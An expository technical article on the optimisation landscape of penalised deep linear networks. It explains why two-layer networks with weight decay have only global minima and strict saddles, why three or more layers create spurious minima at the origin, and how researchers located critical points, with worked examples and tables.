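Because curvature varies along an unpenalised valley, it is hard to explain a network's performance on new data by how flat its minimum is. In the scalar problem, the penalty removes this variation. Kamber and Parhi prove that, away from the critical value, the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at every global minimum. If all weights have size w, then L − 1 of the eigenvalues equal 4λ and the remaining one is

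2Lw^(2L−2) + 4λ − 2Lλ.

The loss (ab − 1)² + 0.1(a² + b²) has two minima, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.4 and 3.6 at both. As the penalty weight λ goes to zero, these minima approach (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the flattest points on the hyperbola ab = 1, where the unpenalised loss is zero. For the three-layer loss (abc − 2)² + 0.1(a² + b² + c²), the Hessian eigenvalues at each global minimum are 0.4, 0.4 and about 14.1.

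Their theorem also covers targets for which the minimiser is zero, but its proof divides by w, so the formula holds only when w is positive. When the minimiser is zero and the network has three or more layers, the product contributes nothing to the second derivatives, so all the eigenvalues of the Hessian equal 2λ.

For matrices, Kamber and Parhi prove a lower bound on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and leave open whether any minimum reaches it. Balance answers this in at least some cases. The trace is

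2λN + 2(‖A₁‖²‖B₁‖² + … + ‖A_L‖²‖B_L‖²),

where N is the number of weights. At a balanced point, the norms of A_l and B_l depend only on the singular values of M and on the input and output dimensions. The trace is therefore the same at every global minimum when M is unique. For two 2 × 2 layers with Y = diag(2, 0) and λ = 0.1, it is 16.8, while the lower bound is 9.2, so no global minimum reaches the bound for this target.

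## Why does a two-layer network with a weight penalty have no spurious minima?

With two weight matrices and a penalty, every critical point of F is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every hidden width, target matrix Y and positive penalty strength.

At a critical point where a hidden unit has zero weights, giving that unit incoming and outgoing weights of size t improves the fit and raises the penalty, both in proportion to t². Which change is larger therefore does not depend on t when t is small. If the improvement in fit is larger, the loss curves downward and the point is a strict saddle. If the increase in penalty is at least as large for every possible unit, the point is a global minimum. A network that already uses all its hidden units needs a further argument,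 in which an existing unit turns towards a better direction.

### Two scalar weights

The smallest example is

F(a, b) = (ab − y)² + λ(a² + b²), with y > 0.

Its Hessian at the origin has diagonal entries 2λ and off-diagonal entries −2y. The eigenvalues are 2(λ − y) in the direction (1, 1) and 2(λ + y) in the direction (1, −1). The penalty raises both eigenvalues by 2λ.

If λ is below y, the first eigenvalue is negative and the origin is a strict saddle. Along the line a = b = t the loss is

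y² − 2(y − λ)t² + t⁴,

which is lowest at t² = y − λ. Every critical point satisfies the balance condition a² = b², and the gradient is zero only at the origin and at the two points a = b = ±√(y − λ). These two points are therefore the global minima. For y = 1 and λ = 0.1, the eigenvalues at the origin are −1.8 and 2.2, and the loss falls from 1 at the origin to 0.19 at the minima.

If λ is at least y, then 2yab ≤ y(a² + b²) ≤ λ(a² + b²), so F(a, b) ≥ y² + a²b². The origin has loss y², so it is the global minimum. This covers the borderline case λ = y, where one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and the Hessian alone doesn't determine whether the origin is a minimum. In that case, the loss along a = b = t is y² + t⁴, which is flat near the origin but rises on both sides.

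The origin changes from a strict saddle to the global minimum at exactly the penalty strength where the other two critical points merge into it. It is not a spurious minimum or a non-strict saddle at any penalty strength.

### A test for global minima

For matrices, let R = Y − M be the residual, the part of the target that the network has not fitted. Setting the gradient of F to zero gives two equations:

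RW₁ᵀ = λW₂ and W₂ᵀR = λW₁.

Suppose that W₁ and W₂ satisfy them, and let V₁ and V₂ be any other weights, with product N = V₂V₁. Expanding the squares gives

F(V₁, V₂) − F(W₁, W₂) = ‖N − M‖² + λ(‖V₁‖² + ‖V₂‖²) − 2⟨N, R⟩.

The penalty on W₁ and W₂ cancels with 2⟨M, R⟩, so it does not appear on the right. The first gradient equation gives ⟨M, R⟩ = ⟨W₂, RW₁ᵀ⟩ = λ‖W₂‖², and the second gives ⟨M, R⟩ = λ‖W₁‖² in the same way.

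Let s be the largest singular value of R. Multiplying a matrix by R increases its norm by at most a factor of s, so

2⟨N, R⟩ = 2⟨V₂, RV₁ᵀ⟩ ≤ 2s‖V₂‖‖V₁‖ ≤ s(‖V₁‖² + ‖V₂‖²).

If s is at most λ, the difference in loss is at least ‖N − M‖², so no other weights have a lower loss, and any weights with the same loss have the same product. A critical point is therefore a global minimum whenever the largest singular value of Y − M is at most λ. This is also the standard optimality condition for the nuclear-norm problem that M solves, but this proof does not use the nuclear norm.

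The argument holds for any number of hidden units in V₁ and V₂, so if a critical point passes the test, even a network with more hidden units cannot have a lower penalised loss.

A critical point can fail the test and still be a global minimum for its own network. Take Y = diag(3, 1) and λ = 0.1. With one hidden unit, the global minimum is M = diag(2.9, 0), where the residual is diag(0.1, 1). The singular value 1 is greater than λ, so the test fails and a second hidden unit would lower the loss. With two hidden units, the global minimum is M = diag(2.9, 0.9), the residual is diag(0.1, 0.1), and the test succeeds.

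### What the hidden units do at a critical point

To show that all other critical points are strict saddles, we need to know their form. The gradient equations determine it almost completely, as Zhou and colleagues show in their appendix.

Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Qᵀ, for an orthogonal matrix Q, rotates the hidden layer without changing M or the penalty. Since the layers are balanced, we can choose Q so that W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ become the same diagonal matrix. Then the incoming weight vector hᵢ and the outgoing weight vector wᵢ of hidden unit i have the same length aᵢ. The incoming vectors of different units are perpendicular to each other, and so are the outgoing vectors.

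For a single unit, the gradient equations become

Rhᵢ = λwᵢ and Rᵀwᵢ = λhᵢ.

If aᵢ is not zero, the unit's weights therefore point along a pair of singular vectors of R whose singular value is exactly λ. The matrix M maps hᵢ to aᵢ²wᵢ, and adding this to the first equation gives

Yhᵢ = (λ + aᵢ²)wᵢ.

The corresponding equation holds for Yᵀ, so the weights also point along a pair of singular vectors of Y, with singular value yᵢ = λ + aᵢ². The unit contributes aᵢ² = yᵢ − λ to M, which is yᵢ soft-thresholded at λ.

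Every critical point therefore corresponds to a choice of which singular values of Y to keep. M reduces each one it keeps by λ and sets the rest to zero. It can keep only singular values above λ, and no more of them than there are hidden units. The residual has singular value λ in each kept direction and the full singular value of Y in each omitted direction, so M passes the test exactly when it omits no singular value above λ.

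Comparing the critical point with V₁ = V₂ = 0 in the formula for the difference in loss gives the loss at any critical point:

F = ‖Y‖² − ‖M‖².

Each singular value y that M keeps lowers the loss by (y − λ)². For Y = diag(3, 1) and λ = 0.1, keeping the 3 lowers the loss from 10 to 1.59, and also keeping the 1 lowers it to 0.78.

A global minimum therefore keeps the largest singular values above λ, up to the number of hidden units. If Y has ten distinct singular values above λ and the network has three hidden units, there are 176 ways to keep at most three of them. Keeping the three largest gives the global minimum, and the other 175 choices give higher losses.

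We still need to find a direction of negative curvature at each of the other critical points. There are two cases, depending on whether the network has a spare hidden unit.

### Growing an idle unit

Suppose that a critical point is not a global minimum and has an idle hidden unit, meaning one whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Then M omits some singular value s of Y above λ, since otherwise it would pass the test for a global minimum. The corresponding left and right singular vectors of Y, u and v, are also singular vectors of the residual, with the same singular value s.

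Now give the idle unit incoming weights tv and outgoing weights tu. The other units do not change, so M becomes M + t²uvᵀ. The change in the loss has three parts:

- the squared size of the change in M contributes t⁴;
- the better fit in the direction of the residual contributes −2st²;
- the penalty on the new weights contributes 2λt².

The total is

−2(s − λ)t² + t⁴.

Since s is above λ, the loss falls as t moves away from zero, until it has dropped by (s − λ)² at t² = s − λ. The unit then contributes s − λ to M, which is the soft-thresholded value, and the network is at another critical point that keeps one more singular value. With enough hidden units, repeating this move leads from the origin to the global minimum. For Y = diag(3, 1) and λ = 0.1, the loss falls by 8.41 on the first move and by 0.81 on the second.

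The move changes the weights by a distance of √2·t, so the second derivative per unit of distance is −2(s − λ). If s is the largest singular value of the residual, no direction has more negative curvature. For changes D₁ and D₂ to the two layers, the second-order change in the loss is

‖D₂W₁ + W₂D₁‖² − 2⟨R, D₂D₁⟩ + λ(‖D₁‖² + ‖D₂‖²),

and this is at least −(s − λ)(‖D₁‖² + ‖D₂‖²). The lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is therefore exactly 2(λ − s), which for two scalar weights at the origin is the value 2(λ − y).

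Escaping a saddle requires changing both layers together. If only the incoming weights of an idle unit change, M stays the same and the penalty rises. With W₂ fixed, F is strictly convex in W₁, so at every critical point W₁ is already the best choice for the current W₂, and the same is true with the layers exchanged. An algorithm that optimises one layer at a time therefore stays at any saddle where it starts. The strict convexity in each layer also means that F has no local maxima.

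An idle unit may be hard to see in the weights, because it can be a combination of several units. For example, in a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, setting all four weights to √0.45 gives a global minimum with M = 0.9 when y = 1 and λ = 0.1. Neither hidden unit has zero weights, but rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees moves the whole product to one unit and leaves the other idle. In general, a critical point has an idle unit after a suitable rotation whenever the rank of M is smaller than the hidden width.

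This covers every network whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. M has only as many singular values as that narrower width, so if the network omits one of them, at least one hidden unit is unused.

### Turning a unit when none is idle

A narrow hidden layer can have all its units in use at a critical point that is not a global minimum. In that case, M keeps some singular value yᵢ of Y while omitting a larger one, yⱼ, because otherwise it would keep the largest singular values and be a global minimum.

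Let (uᵢ, vᵢ) and (uⱼ, vⱼ) be the singular vectors. The unit that keeps yᵢ has outgoing weights aᵢuᵢ and incoming weights aᵢvᵢ. Turn both towards the omitted direction by the same angle θ:

- outgoing weights aᵢ(cos θ uᵢ + sin θ uⱼ);
- incoming weights aᵢ(cos θ vᵢ + sin θ vⱼ).

The weights keep their lengths, so the penalty does not change, and neither does ‖M‖². In the expanded error, only the term −2⟨M, Y⟩ changes. The unit's contribution to ⟨M, Y⟩ goes from aᵢ²yᵢ to aᵢ²(yᵢ cos²θ + yⱼ sin²θ), so the loss changes by

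−2aᵢ²(yⱼ − yᵢ) sin²θ.

The loss falls steadily until the unit has turned by 90 degrees. Per unit of distance in the weights, the curvature at θ = 0 is −2(yⱼ − yᵢ), which does not depend on the penalty strength. The penalty strength affects which singular values M can keep, but not how strongly the surface curves downward when M keeps a smaller singular value and omits a larger one.

With one hidden unit, Y = diag(3, 1) and λ = 0.1, the critical point where the unit fits the 1 has loss 9.19. Rotating the unit's input and output weights by 90 degrees lowers the loss to 5.59. The unit is now aligned with the 3, but its contribution to M is still 0.9. Increasing that contribution to 2.9 lowers the loss to 1.59, the global minimum for this network.

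Zhou and colleagues use a straight line instead of a rotation. They add tuⱼ to the outgoing weights and tvⱼ to the incoming weights of the weakest unit. For F, this changes the loss by

−2(yⱼ − λ − aᵢ²)t² + t⁴.

Setting aᵢ to zero gives the formula for an idle unit, and substituting aᵢ² = yᵢ − λ gives the same curvature as the rotation, so a single move handles both cases. The existing contribution aᵢ² raises the curvature because the new weights also multiply the old ones, which adds unwanted off-diagonal terms to M.

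The table lists every type of critical point for Y = diag(3, 1) and λ = 0.1.

| Hidden units | Singular values that M keeps | Loss | Lowest Hessian eigenvalue | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10 | −5.8 | Strict saddle |
| 1 | 1 | 9.19 | −4 | Strict saddle |
| 1 | 3 | 1.59 | 0.4 | Global minimum |
| 2 | None | 10 | −5.8 | Strict saddle |
| 2 | 1 | 9.19 | −5.8 | Strict saddle |
| 2 | 3 | 1.59 | −1.8 | Strict saddle |
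| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.78 | 0 | Global minimum |

The last row contains a zero because rotating the two hidden units leaves the loss unchanged. Adding a second hidden unit turns the point that keeps only the 3 from a global minimum into a strict saddle.

Every saddle is strict, but its downward curvature is weak when the gap that produces it is small. If Y has a singular value of 0.101 and λ is 0.1, the Hessian at the point that omits only this singular value has a lowest eigenvalue of −0.002, and the loss there is only 0.000001 above the minimum. A small gap between two large singular values can leave the loss further above the minimum. With one hidden unit, Y = diag(3, 2.99) and λ = 0.1, the saddle that keeps 2.99 instead of 3 has a lowest eigenvalue of −0.02, and its loss is about 0.058 above the minimum.

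### The full theorem for two layers

Zhou and colleagues proved their theorem while trying to explain neural collapse, a regular pattern that appears in the last layer of trained classifiers. In their model, W₂ is the last layer of a network, and W₁ is replaced by a matrix of the features that the earlier layers compute for each training example. They treat these features as free variables to optimise, which makes the problem a penalised two-layer factorisation.

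Chen and colleagues restate the theorem for F and list all the global minima. Besides the lemma by Zhou and colleagues, they credit an earlier one by Tao, Pan and Bi. If the layers have penalty strengths λ₁ and λ₂, let μ = √(λ₁λ₂). Write Y = UΣVᵀ, and let k be the smallest of the three layer widths: input, hidden and output. The global minima are exactly the weights

W₁ = QS₁Vᵀ and W₂ = US₂Qᵀ,

where Q is any orthogonal matrix that acts on the hidden layer. S₁ and S₂ are zero except for their first k diagonal entries, which are zero if yᵢ ≤ μ and otherwise

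(λ₂/λ₁)^(1/4)·√(yᵢ − μ) in S₁ and (λ₁/λ₂)^(1/4)·√(yᵢ − μ) in S₂.

Every other critical point is a strict saddle.

The product M depends on the two penalty strengths only through μ, their geometric mean. With λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 0.1, μ is 0.2. A singular value of 1 in Y becomes 0.8 in M, and the corresponding singular values of W₁ and W₂ are about 0.63 and 1.26. If both strengths were 0.2, M would be the same, but W₁ and W₂ would have equal singular values.

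Both penalty strengths must be positive. If only one layer has a penalty, μ is zero and there may be no global minimum. For example, (ab − 1)² + 0.1b² gets arbitrarily close to zero as b shrinks and a grows to keep ab = 1, but it never equals zero. Zhou and colleagues point out the same problem in an earlier model of classifiers, which penalised the last layer but not the features. Without an extra normalisation step, the last layer's weights would shrink to zero and the features would grow without limit.

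The theorem does not require the singular values of Y to be distinct or the hidden layer to be wide. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier analyses with equal penalties covered only some hidden widths. One required the width to equal the rank of the optimal M, and another required it to be relatively large.

Many classifiers also add a constant vector, called a bias, to the output. Zhou and colleagues prove that the surface is still benign if the bias has its own penalty and there are more hidden units than classes. W₂ then always maps some hidden direction to zero, and growing a unit along that direction does not involve the bias. They expect the strict saddle property to hold for every width but leave the proof for future work.

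The weight penalty balances the layers by itself, but some earlier work added a separate term to do this. For whitened data, Zhu and colleagues analysed the unpenalised loss plus a multiple of ‖W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ‖². This term removes many critical points without changing the minimum value of the loss. Li, Zhu and Tang (2017) showed in *Geometry of Factored Nuclear Norm Regularization* that the term is unnecessary when the two factors already have a squared-norm penalty.

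### Idle units and other convex losses

The idle-unit argument also works if the squared loss ‖M − Y‖² is replaced by any convex differentiable function ℓ(M), such as the cross-entropy loss for classification, and the penalty λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) stays the same. Haeffele and Vidal (2015) proved in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* that, for these losses, any local minimum with an idle hidden unit is a global minimum.

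Their proof gives the idle unit incoming weights √ε·p and outgoing weights √ε·q, where p and q are arbitrary vectors and ε is a small positive number. M changes by εqpᵀ, and the penalty rises by ελ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²). At a local minimum the total cannot fall. Dividing by ε and letting it go to zero gives

2⟨qpᵀ, G⟩ ≤ λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), where G = −½∇ℓ(M).

For the squared loss, G is the residual R. Choosing p and q as singular vectors of G shows that G's largest singular value is at most λ, which is the condition for a global minimum. The rest of the proof is the same as for the squared loss, except that it uses the inequality ℓ(N) ≥ ℓ(M) − 2⟨N − M, G⟩, which holds for every convex ℓ, instead of expanding the square.

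Dividing by ε works because the penalty and the product of the weight matrices have the same degree, so doubling all the weights of a two-layer network multiplies both by four. Haeffele and Vidal require this match in their theory, which also covers other penalties and some networks with nonlinear layers. A squared-norm penalty on three layers does not meet the requirement, because doubling the weights multiplies the penalty by four but the product by eight.

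They use the theorem to test whether a local minimum is global. If the point is still a local minimum after an idle unit is added to the network, it is global. They also use the theorem to build an algorithm that descends to a local minimum, adds an idle unit if the network has none, and continues to descend if the loss can now fall. For Y = diag(3, 1) and λ = 0.1, a network with one hidden unit stops at a loss of 1.59. After the algorithm adds a second unit, the loss falls to 0.78, and a third unit would not lower it further.

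Haeffele and Vidal also proved that if there are more hidden units than entries in M, every starting point is connected to a global minimum by a path on which the loss never rises. At a local minimum without an idle unit, the units' contributions to M must be linearly dependent, because there are more of them than entries in M. Some units can then be strengthened and others weakened, without changing M or the penalty, until one unit is idle. For example, if two units each contribute 0.45 to a scalar product of 0.9, one can grow to 0.9 while the other shrinks to zero.

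For linear networks, far fewer units are enough. Suppose there are 100 inputs and 10 outputs, so that M has 1,000 entries, and at least ten hidden units. If M has rank below ten at a critical point, rotating the hidden layer produces an idle unit, and the theorem applies. If M has rank ten, the gradient equations, with G in place of R, imply that all ten singular values of G equal λ, so the point passes the test. Every local minimum is therefore global, for any convex differentiable loss, once the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output. Laurent and von Brecht's result for the loss without a penalty requires the same width.

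Haeffele and Vidal's theorem does not cover saddles, and they warn that it can be hard to verify that a critical point is a local minimum. With two linear layers and a twice-differentiable loss, the curvature is enough to classify any critical point that has an idle unit. Growing the idle unit by a small amount t along the singular vectors of G for its largest singular value s changes the loss by −2(s − λ)t² plus terms of order t⁴. The critical point is therefore a strict saddle if s is above λ and a global minimum otherwise, and checking this requires only the largest singular value of G. Zhou and colleagues note that this technique, which an earlier study used for the cross-entropy loss, works for any smooth convex loss with weight decay.

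*Burer-Monteiro factorizability of nuclear norm regularized optimization* (2025) gives a similar result for critical points whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. If the weight matrices at such a point have rank below the hidden width, M is a stationary point of the corresponding nuclear-norm problem. The paper also observes that M is closer to being stationary when its smallest singular value is nearer zero.

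With the squared loss, if no direction has negative curvature and every unit is in use, the largest singular value that M omits is at most yᵢ = λ + aᵢ², where aᵢ² is the smallest singular value of M. Adding one more hidden unit can therefore lower the minimum loss by at most aᵢ⁴. For example, if the weakest unit of a trained network contributes 0.01 to M, another unit would lower the loss by at most 0.0001.

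Narrow networks with all their units in use are harder to analyse for other losses, because the rotation argument relies on the squared loss, for which the units' weights point along singular vectors of a fixed matrix Y. Li and colleagues note that spurious minima can appear in weighted low-rank approximation, in which some entries of the error count much more than others.

They prove that the surface is benign if the hidden width is at least the rank of the optimal M and the loss's largest curvature in low-rank directions is at most 1.5 times its smallest. For the squared loss with whitened data, this ratio is 1. Their theorem also gives an upper bound on the lowest Hessian eigenvalue at each saddle, but the bound is loose because the theorem is so general. For Y = diag(3, 1), λ = 0.1 and two hidden units, it guarantees that the Hessian of F at the origin has an eigenvalue of −0.216 or lower,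 while the lowest eigenvalue is actually −5.8.

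## Why do spurious minima appear with three or more layers?

With three or more weight matrices, the point where every weight is zero is a local minimum of F, however weak the penalty and however strong the target. Growing an idle hidden unit by a small amount t raises the penalty in proportion to t² at any depth. With two layers, the improvement in fit is also proportional to t², so a strong enough target makes the loss fall immediately. With L ≥ 3 layers, the improvement is proportional to t^L, which is much smaller than t² when t is small, so the loss rises before it can fall.

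### Growing a direction from zero

Let y be a singular value of Y with singular vectors u and v, and start with all weights at zero. To add this direction to M, the network needs a chain of weights through every layer: incoming weights tv in the first layer, a single weight t in each middle layer and outgoing weights tu in the last. The product is then t^L·uvᵀ, and the loss changes by

Lλt² − 2yt^L + t^(2L).

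For L = 2, the first two terms are both quadratic, and the loss falls if y is greater than λ. For L = 3, the change is 3λt² − 2yt³ + t⁶, which is positive for every t up to 3λ/(2y). Increasing y shortens this interval but never removes it. With y = 1,000 and λ = 0.001, the loss still rises until t is about 0.000001 and stays above its starting value until t is about 0.0000015.

This calculation covers only one kind of change to the weights. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, cover all of them by counting degrees. When L is at least three, the unpenalised loss has no terms of degree one or two in the weights, so its Hessian at the origin is zero. Only the penalty contributes there, and the Hessian of F is 2λ times the identity matrix. All its eigenvalues are positive, so the origin is a local minimum. (The proposition as printed has λ instead of 2λ, but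 the proof derives 2λ.)

The degree count does not depend on the data, so the inputs need not be whitened. Ziyin and colleagues state the result for networks with one output and at least two hidden layers (three or more weight matrices), but the count is the same for any number of outputs. It also holds if random noise multiplies the hidden units, as in dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. If the layers have different penalty strengths, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are 2λ_l for the weights of layer l.

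Adding hidden units does not remove the spurious minimum at the origin, where every unit's weights are all zero. In a two-layer network, a local minimum where some hidden unit has all-zero weights is always global, but Haeffele and Vidal's proof requires the penalty and the product of the weights to have the same degree. For three scalar weights, the degrees would match if the penalty were λ(|a|³ + |b|³ + |c|³). With y = 1 and λ = 0.1, setting all three weights to t would then change the loss by −1.7t³ + t⁶, which is negative for small positive t, so the origin would not be a local minimum.

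The region around the origin where the loss is higher than at the origin has a simple lower bound. Let w² be the average of the squared layer norms ‖W₁‖², …, ‖W_L‖², and let y₁ be the largest singular value of Y. The inner product ⟨M, Y⟩ is at most y₁ times the product of the layer norms, which is at most w^L. Therefore

F − ‖Y‖² ≥ Lλw² − 2y₁w^L,

and the right-hand side is positive whenever w is between zero and (Lλ/(2y₁))^(1/(L−2)). For three layers with y₁ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss exceeds its value at the origin for all non-zero weights with w below 0.15.

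### Three scalar weights

The smallest deep example shows the whole surface:

F(a, b, c) = (abc − 1)² + λ(a² + b² + c²).

Balance means that the three weights have the same absolute value at every critical point. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero and multiplying by a gives abc(1 − abc) = λa², so at every critical point other than the origin the product lies between 0 and 1. Either none or two of the weights are then negative. Flipping the signs of two weights leaves the loss unchanged, so it is enough to set all three weights to the same number w ≥ 0. The loss becomes

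(w³ − 1)² + 3λw²,

and its derivative is 6w(w⁴ − w + λ). For λ = 0.1, this is zero at three values of w:

| w | Product | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Spurious local minimum |
| 0.100 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.199 | Strict saddle |
| 0.964 | 0.896 | 0.290 | 0.4, 0.4, 4.98 | Global minimum |

Each of the two non-zero values of w has four sign patterns, so with the origin the surface has nine critical points. The saddle is the barrier between the origin and a global minimum. It is the highest point between them on the line a = b = c, but making the weights slightly unequal there raises the loss.

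Every path from the origin to a global minimum crosses this barrier. If the three weights have a positive product p, the penalty is at least 0.3p^(2/3), so the loss is at least (p − 1)² + 0.3p^(2/3). Along the path, p changes continuously from 0 to 0.896, so at some point it equals 0.001, its value at the saddle. At that point the loss is at least 1.001.

The barrier is only 0.001 high, and the loss falls by 0.71 on the far side. A network that starts with weights above 0.1 on this line is already past the barrier, so whether this minimum affects training depends on the starting weights.

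### Three ranges of penalty strength

The non-zero critical points of the scalar example satisfy

w − w⁴ = λ.

The left-hand side is zero at w = 0, rises to a maximum of about 0.472 at w ≈ 0.630 and returns to zero at w = 1. For λ below this maximum, the equation has two solutions. The smaller is the barrier, and the larger is a local minimum.

To find the global minimum, compare the loss at the larger solution with the loss at the origin, which is always 1. The two are equal at λ = (1/2)^(4/3) ≈ 0.397, the threshold that follows from Kamber and Parhi's formula. At this strength, the larger solution has product ½, an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.75. The penalty strengths fall into three ranges:

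- Below about 0.397, the non-zero minimum is global and the origin is spurious.
- Between about 0.397 and 0.472, the origin is global and the non-zero minimum is spurious.
- Above about 0.472, the origin is the only critical point.

In the middle range, for example at λ = 0.45, the non-zero minimum is at w ≈ 0.723 with loss 1.093, and the barrier is at w ≈ 0.527 with loss 1.104. A network that has fitted the target is therefore at a local minimum with a higher loss than a network that outputs zero.

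At the upper end of this range, the barrier and the non-zero minimum merge at w ≈ 0.630, where the loss is 1.125. The loss increases with w through this point, but its second derivative along the line is zero there. The merged point is a non-strict saddle. The exceptional penalty strengths in the classification for matrices come from such mergers.

A two-layer network has no such ranges, because its non-zero minimum merges into the origin at λ = y, exactly where the origin stops being a saddle. With three layers, the non-zero minimum disappears at w = 0.630, far from the origin, so two minima coexist over a wide range of λ.

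Other targets have the same three ranges of penalty strength, with different boundaries. Measuring the weights in units of y^(1/L) turns the scalar loss into y² times the loss for a target of 1 with penalty strength λ/y^(2−2/L). For three layers, both boundaries therefore grow in proportion to y^(4/3). For a target of 8, they are 16 times as large as for a target of 1, or about 6.35 and 7.56.

The scalar example also gives the boundaries for a single-output network of any width with whitened data, because Y is then a row vector and its only singular value is its length. Ziyin and colleagues study single-output networks with general data. They measure the strength of the target by the length of the average of input times output, which equals y for whitened data.

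They give one condition under which non-zero solutions of the gradient equations exist and another under which the global minimum is non-zero. For whitened data without noise, the first condition becomes, in the notation of F,

λ ≤ (L/(2L − 2))·y·((L − 2)y/(2L − 2))^((L−2)/L),

which gives 0.472 for L = 3 and y = 1. The condition is then exact, and it agrees with the one that Chen and colleagues derive from the merging of the two solutions. The second condition becomes

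y² ≥ (L − 1)²·λ^(L/(L−1))/(L − 2)^((L−2)/(L−1)),

which gives 0.397 in the same example. Together with the local minimum at the origin, it proves that a deep network has a spurious minimum whenever the penalty is weak enough for the network to learn something.

For data that are not whitened, the conditions leave some values of λ undecided. Suppose the input covariance has eigenvalues between 1 and 8, L = 3 and the target strength is 1. The first condition then guarantees non-zero solutions for λ up to 0.236, and a companion condition rules them out above 0.472. Between these values, whether non-zero solutions exist depends on how the target lies relative to the covariance.

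Noise in the hidden units narrows the range in which the network can learn. With whitened data, hidden layers of width d and noise of variance σ² on each hidden unit, the largest λ that allows non-zero solutions shrinks by the factor

(d/(d + σ²))^((L−1)(L−2)/L).

Dropout that switches off half the units and doubles the rest has σ² = 1. For hidden layers of width 32, the factor is 0.98 with three weight matrices, 0.80 with ten and about 0.05 with a hundred. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that the penalty should become weaker as such a network gets deeper.

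### The barrier moves outward with depth

For L scalar weights of equal size w, the non-zero critical points satisfy

w^(L−2)·(y − w^L) = λ.

At the barrier w^L is usually much smaller than y, so dropping it gives the approximate position

w ≈ (λ/y)^(1/(L−2)).

The true position is always slightly larger because y − w^L is less than y, so the formula is also a lower bound on the size of the weights at every non-zero critical point. Ziyin and colleagues prove this bound for single-output networks and interpret it as an estimate of the radius of the minimum at the origin. Their bound is on the size of a single entry and has an extra factor of 1/d, where d is the hidden width. In their solutions, all entries of a middle layer have the same absolute value, so the layer's norm is d times the size of an entry, and the bound on the norm does not depend on the width.

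When λ/y is below 1, the exponent 1/(L − 2) moves the barrier towards 1 as the network gets deeper. The table shows this for y = 1, and its last three columns use λ = 0.1.

| Weight matrices | Origin is spurious below λ = | Non-zero minimum exists below λ = | w at the barrier | Loss at the barrier | Loss at the non-zero minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.472 | 0.100 | 1.001 | 0.290 |
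| 4 | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.318 | 1.020 | 0.389 |
| 6 | 0.172 | 0.326 | 0.567 | 1.128 | 0.589 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.756 | 1.453 | 0.989 |

The approximate formula gives 0.750 for ten layers, close to the exact 0.756. The barrier also becomes higher with more layers. Its height above the loss at the origin is approximately (L − 2)λw², which is 0.001 for three layers and 0.45 for ten.

With ten layers and λ = 0.1, the origin is a spurious minimum, but its loss is only about 0.011 higher than that of the non-zero minimum. The loss must rise by 0.453 on the way from the origin to that minimum. At λ = 0.2, the same network has a non-zero local minimum with a loss of about 1.95, almost twice the loss at the origin.

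As layers are added, the barrier moves farther from zero even if the total penalty strength Lλ stays fixed. With Lλ = 0.3, it is at w ≈ 0.10 for three layers and at w ≈ 0.65 for ten.

In a matrix problem, each singular value of Y that the network has not yet fitted has its own barrier. A deep network can therefore have several spurious minima, in which it fits some singular values and leaves others at zero.

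### How researchers found the spurious minima

The first examples came from a linear network with a continuum of layers, which Taghvaei, Kim and Mehta studied in *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks*. The signal x changes with depth t at the rate A_t·x, where the matrix A_t contains the weights at depth t, and the penalty is proportional to the integral of ‖A_t‖². They proved that without a penalty every critical point of this model is a global minimum.

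In one example with a penalty, the network must rotate the plane by 90 degrees. Turning by 450 degrees, or by 270 degrees in the opposite direction, gives the same output, so without a penalty all these solutions are equally good. The penalty grows with the square of the angle, so it is about nine times as large for the 270-degree solution as for the 90-degree one. If the penalty strength is small enough, the 270-degree solution is still a local minimum, because any slightly smaller turn gives the wrong output.

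When these solutions were followed numerically as the penalty strength changed, each longer rotation remained a local minimum up to a maximum strength, where it met a saddle and disappeared. This maximum was lower for longer rotations. As the penalty strength went to zero, the saddle moved to infinity, towards networks whose output shrinks to zero.

The continuous network has spurious minima because a rotation matrix has many logarithms, one for each number of full turns. When the target is a single positive number, the logarithm is unique, and a weak penalty leaves only one critical point. This mechanism differs from the one that makes the origin a local minimum in networks with three or more layers. With all its weights at zero, the continuous network passes its input through unchanged, and small weights change its output in direct proportion to their size. The improvement in fit is therefore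 of first order, and the origin is not a critical point unless the target is the identity.

*The Loss Surface of Deep Linear Networks* (Mehta, Chen and colleagues, 2018) searches ordinary layered networks for spurious minima by computing every critical point. This is possible because the gradient equations of a linear network are polynomials in the weights. The method, polynomial homotopy continuation, starts from a simpler system whose solutions are all known, gradually deforms it into the gradient equations, and tracks every solution along the way. With suitable precautions, it reaches all the isolated complex solutions, and the real ones are the critical points of the loss.

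The number of solutions limits the method to very small networks. For three 2 × 2 weight matrices (12 weights) and one training example, the equations had 641 complex solutions, of which at most 65 were real. The tightest general upper bound computed on the number of complex solutions was 770,048.

The method requires isolated solutions, but with an equal penalty on all weights, the hidden layers can rotate without changing the loss, which produces curves of critical points. Mehta and colleagues therefore gave each weight its own random penalty and proved that, for almost every choice of penalties, all critical points are isolated. They then solved 1,000 random problems for each of a range of network sizes and data sets, and some of these problems had local minima that were not global.

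The example printed in full has three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs. It has four global minima with a loss of 7.137 and four spurious ones with a loss of 7.168. Depth does not cause these spurious minima, since the network has only two weight matrices. They do not conflict with the theorem for two layers, which requires the same penalty strength for all the weights within a layer.

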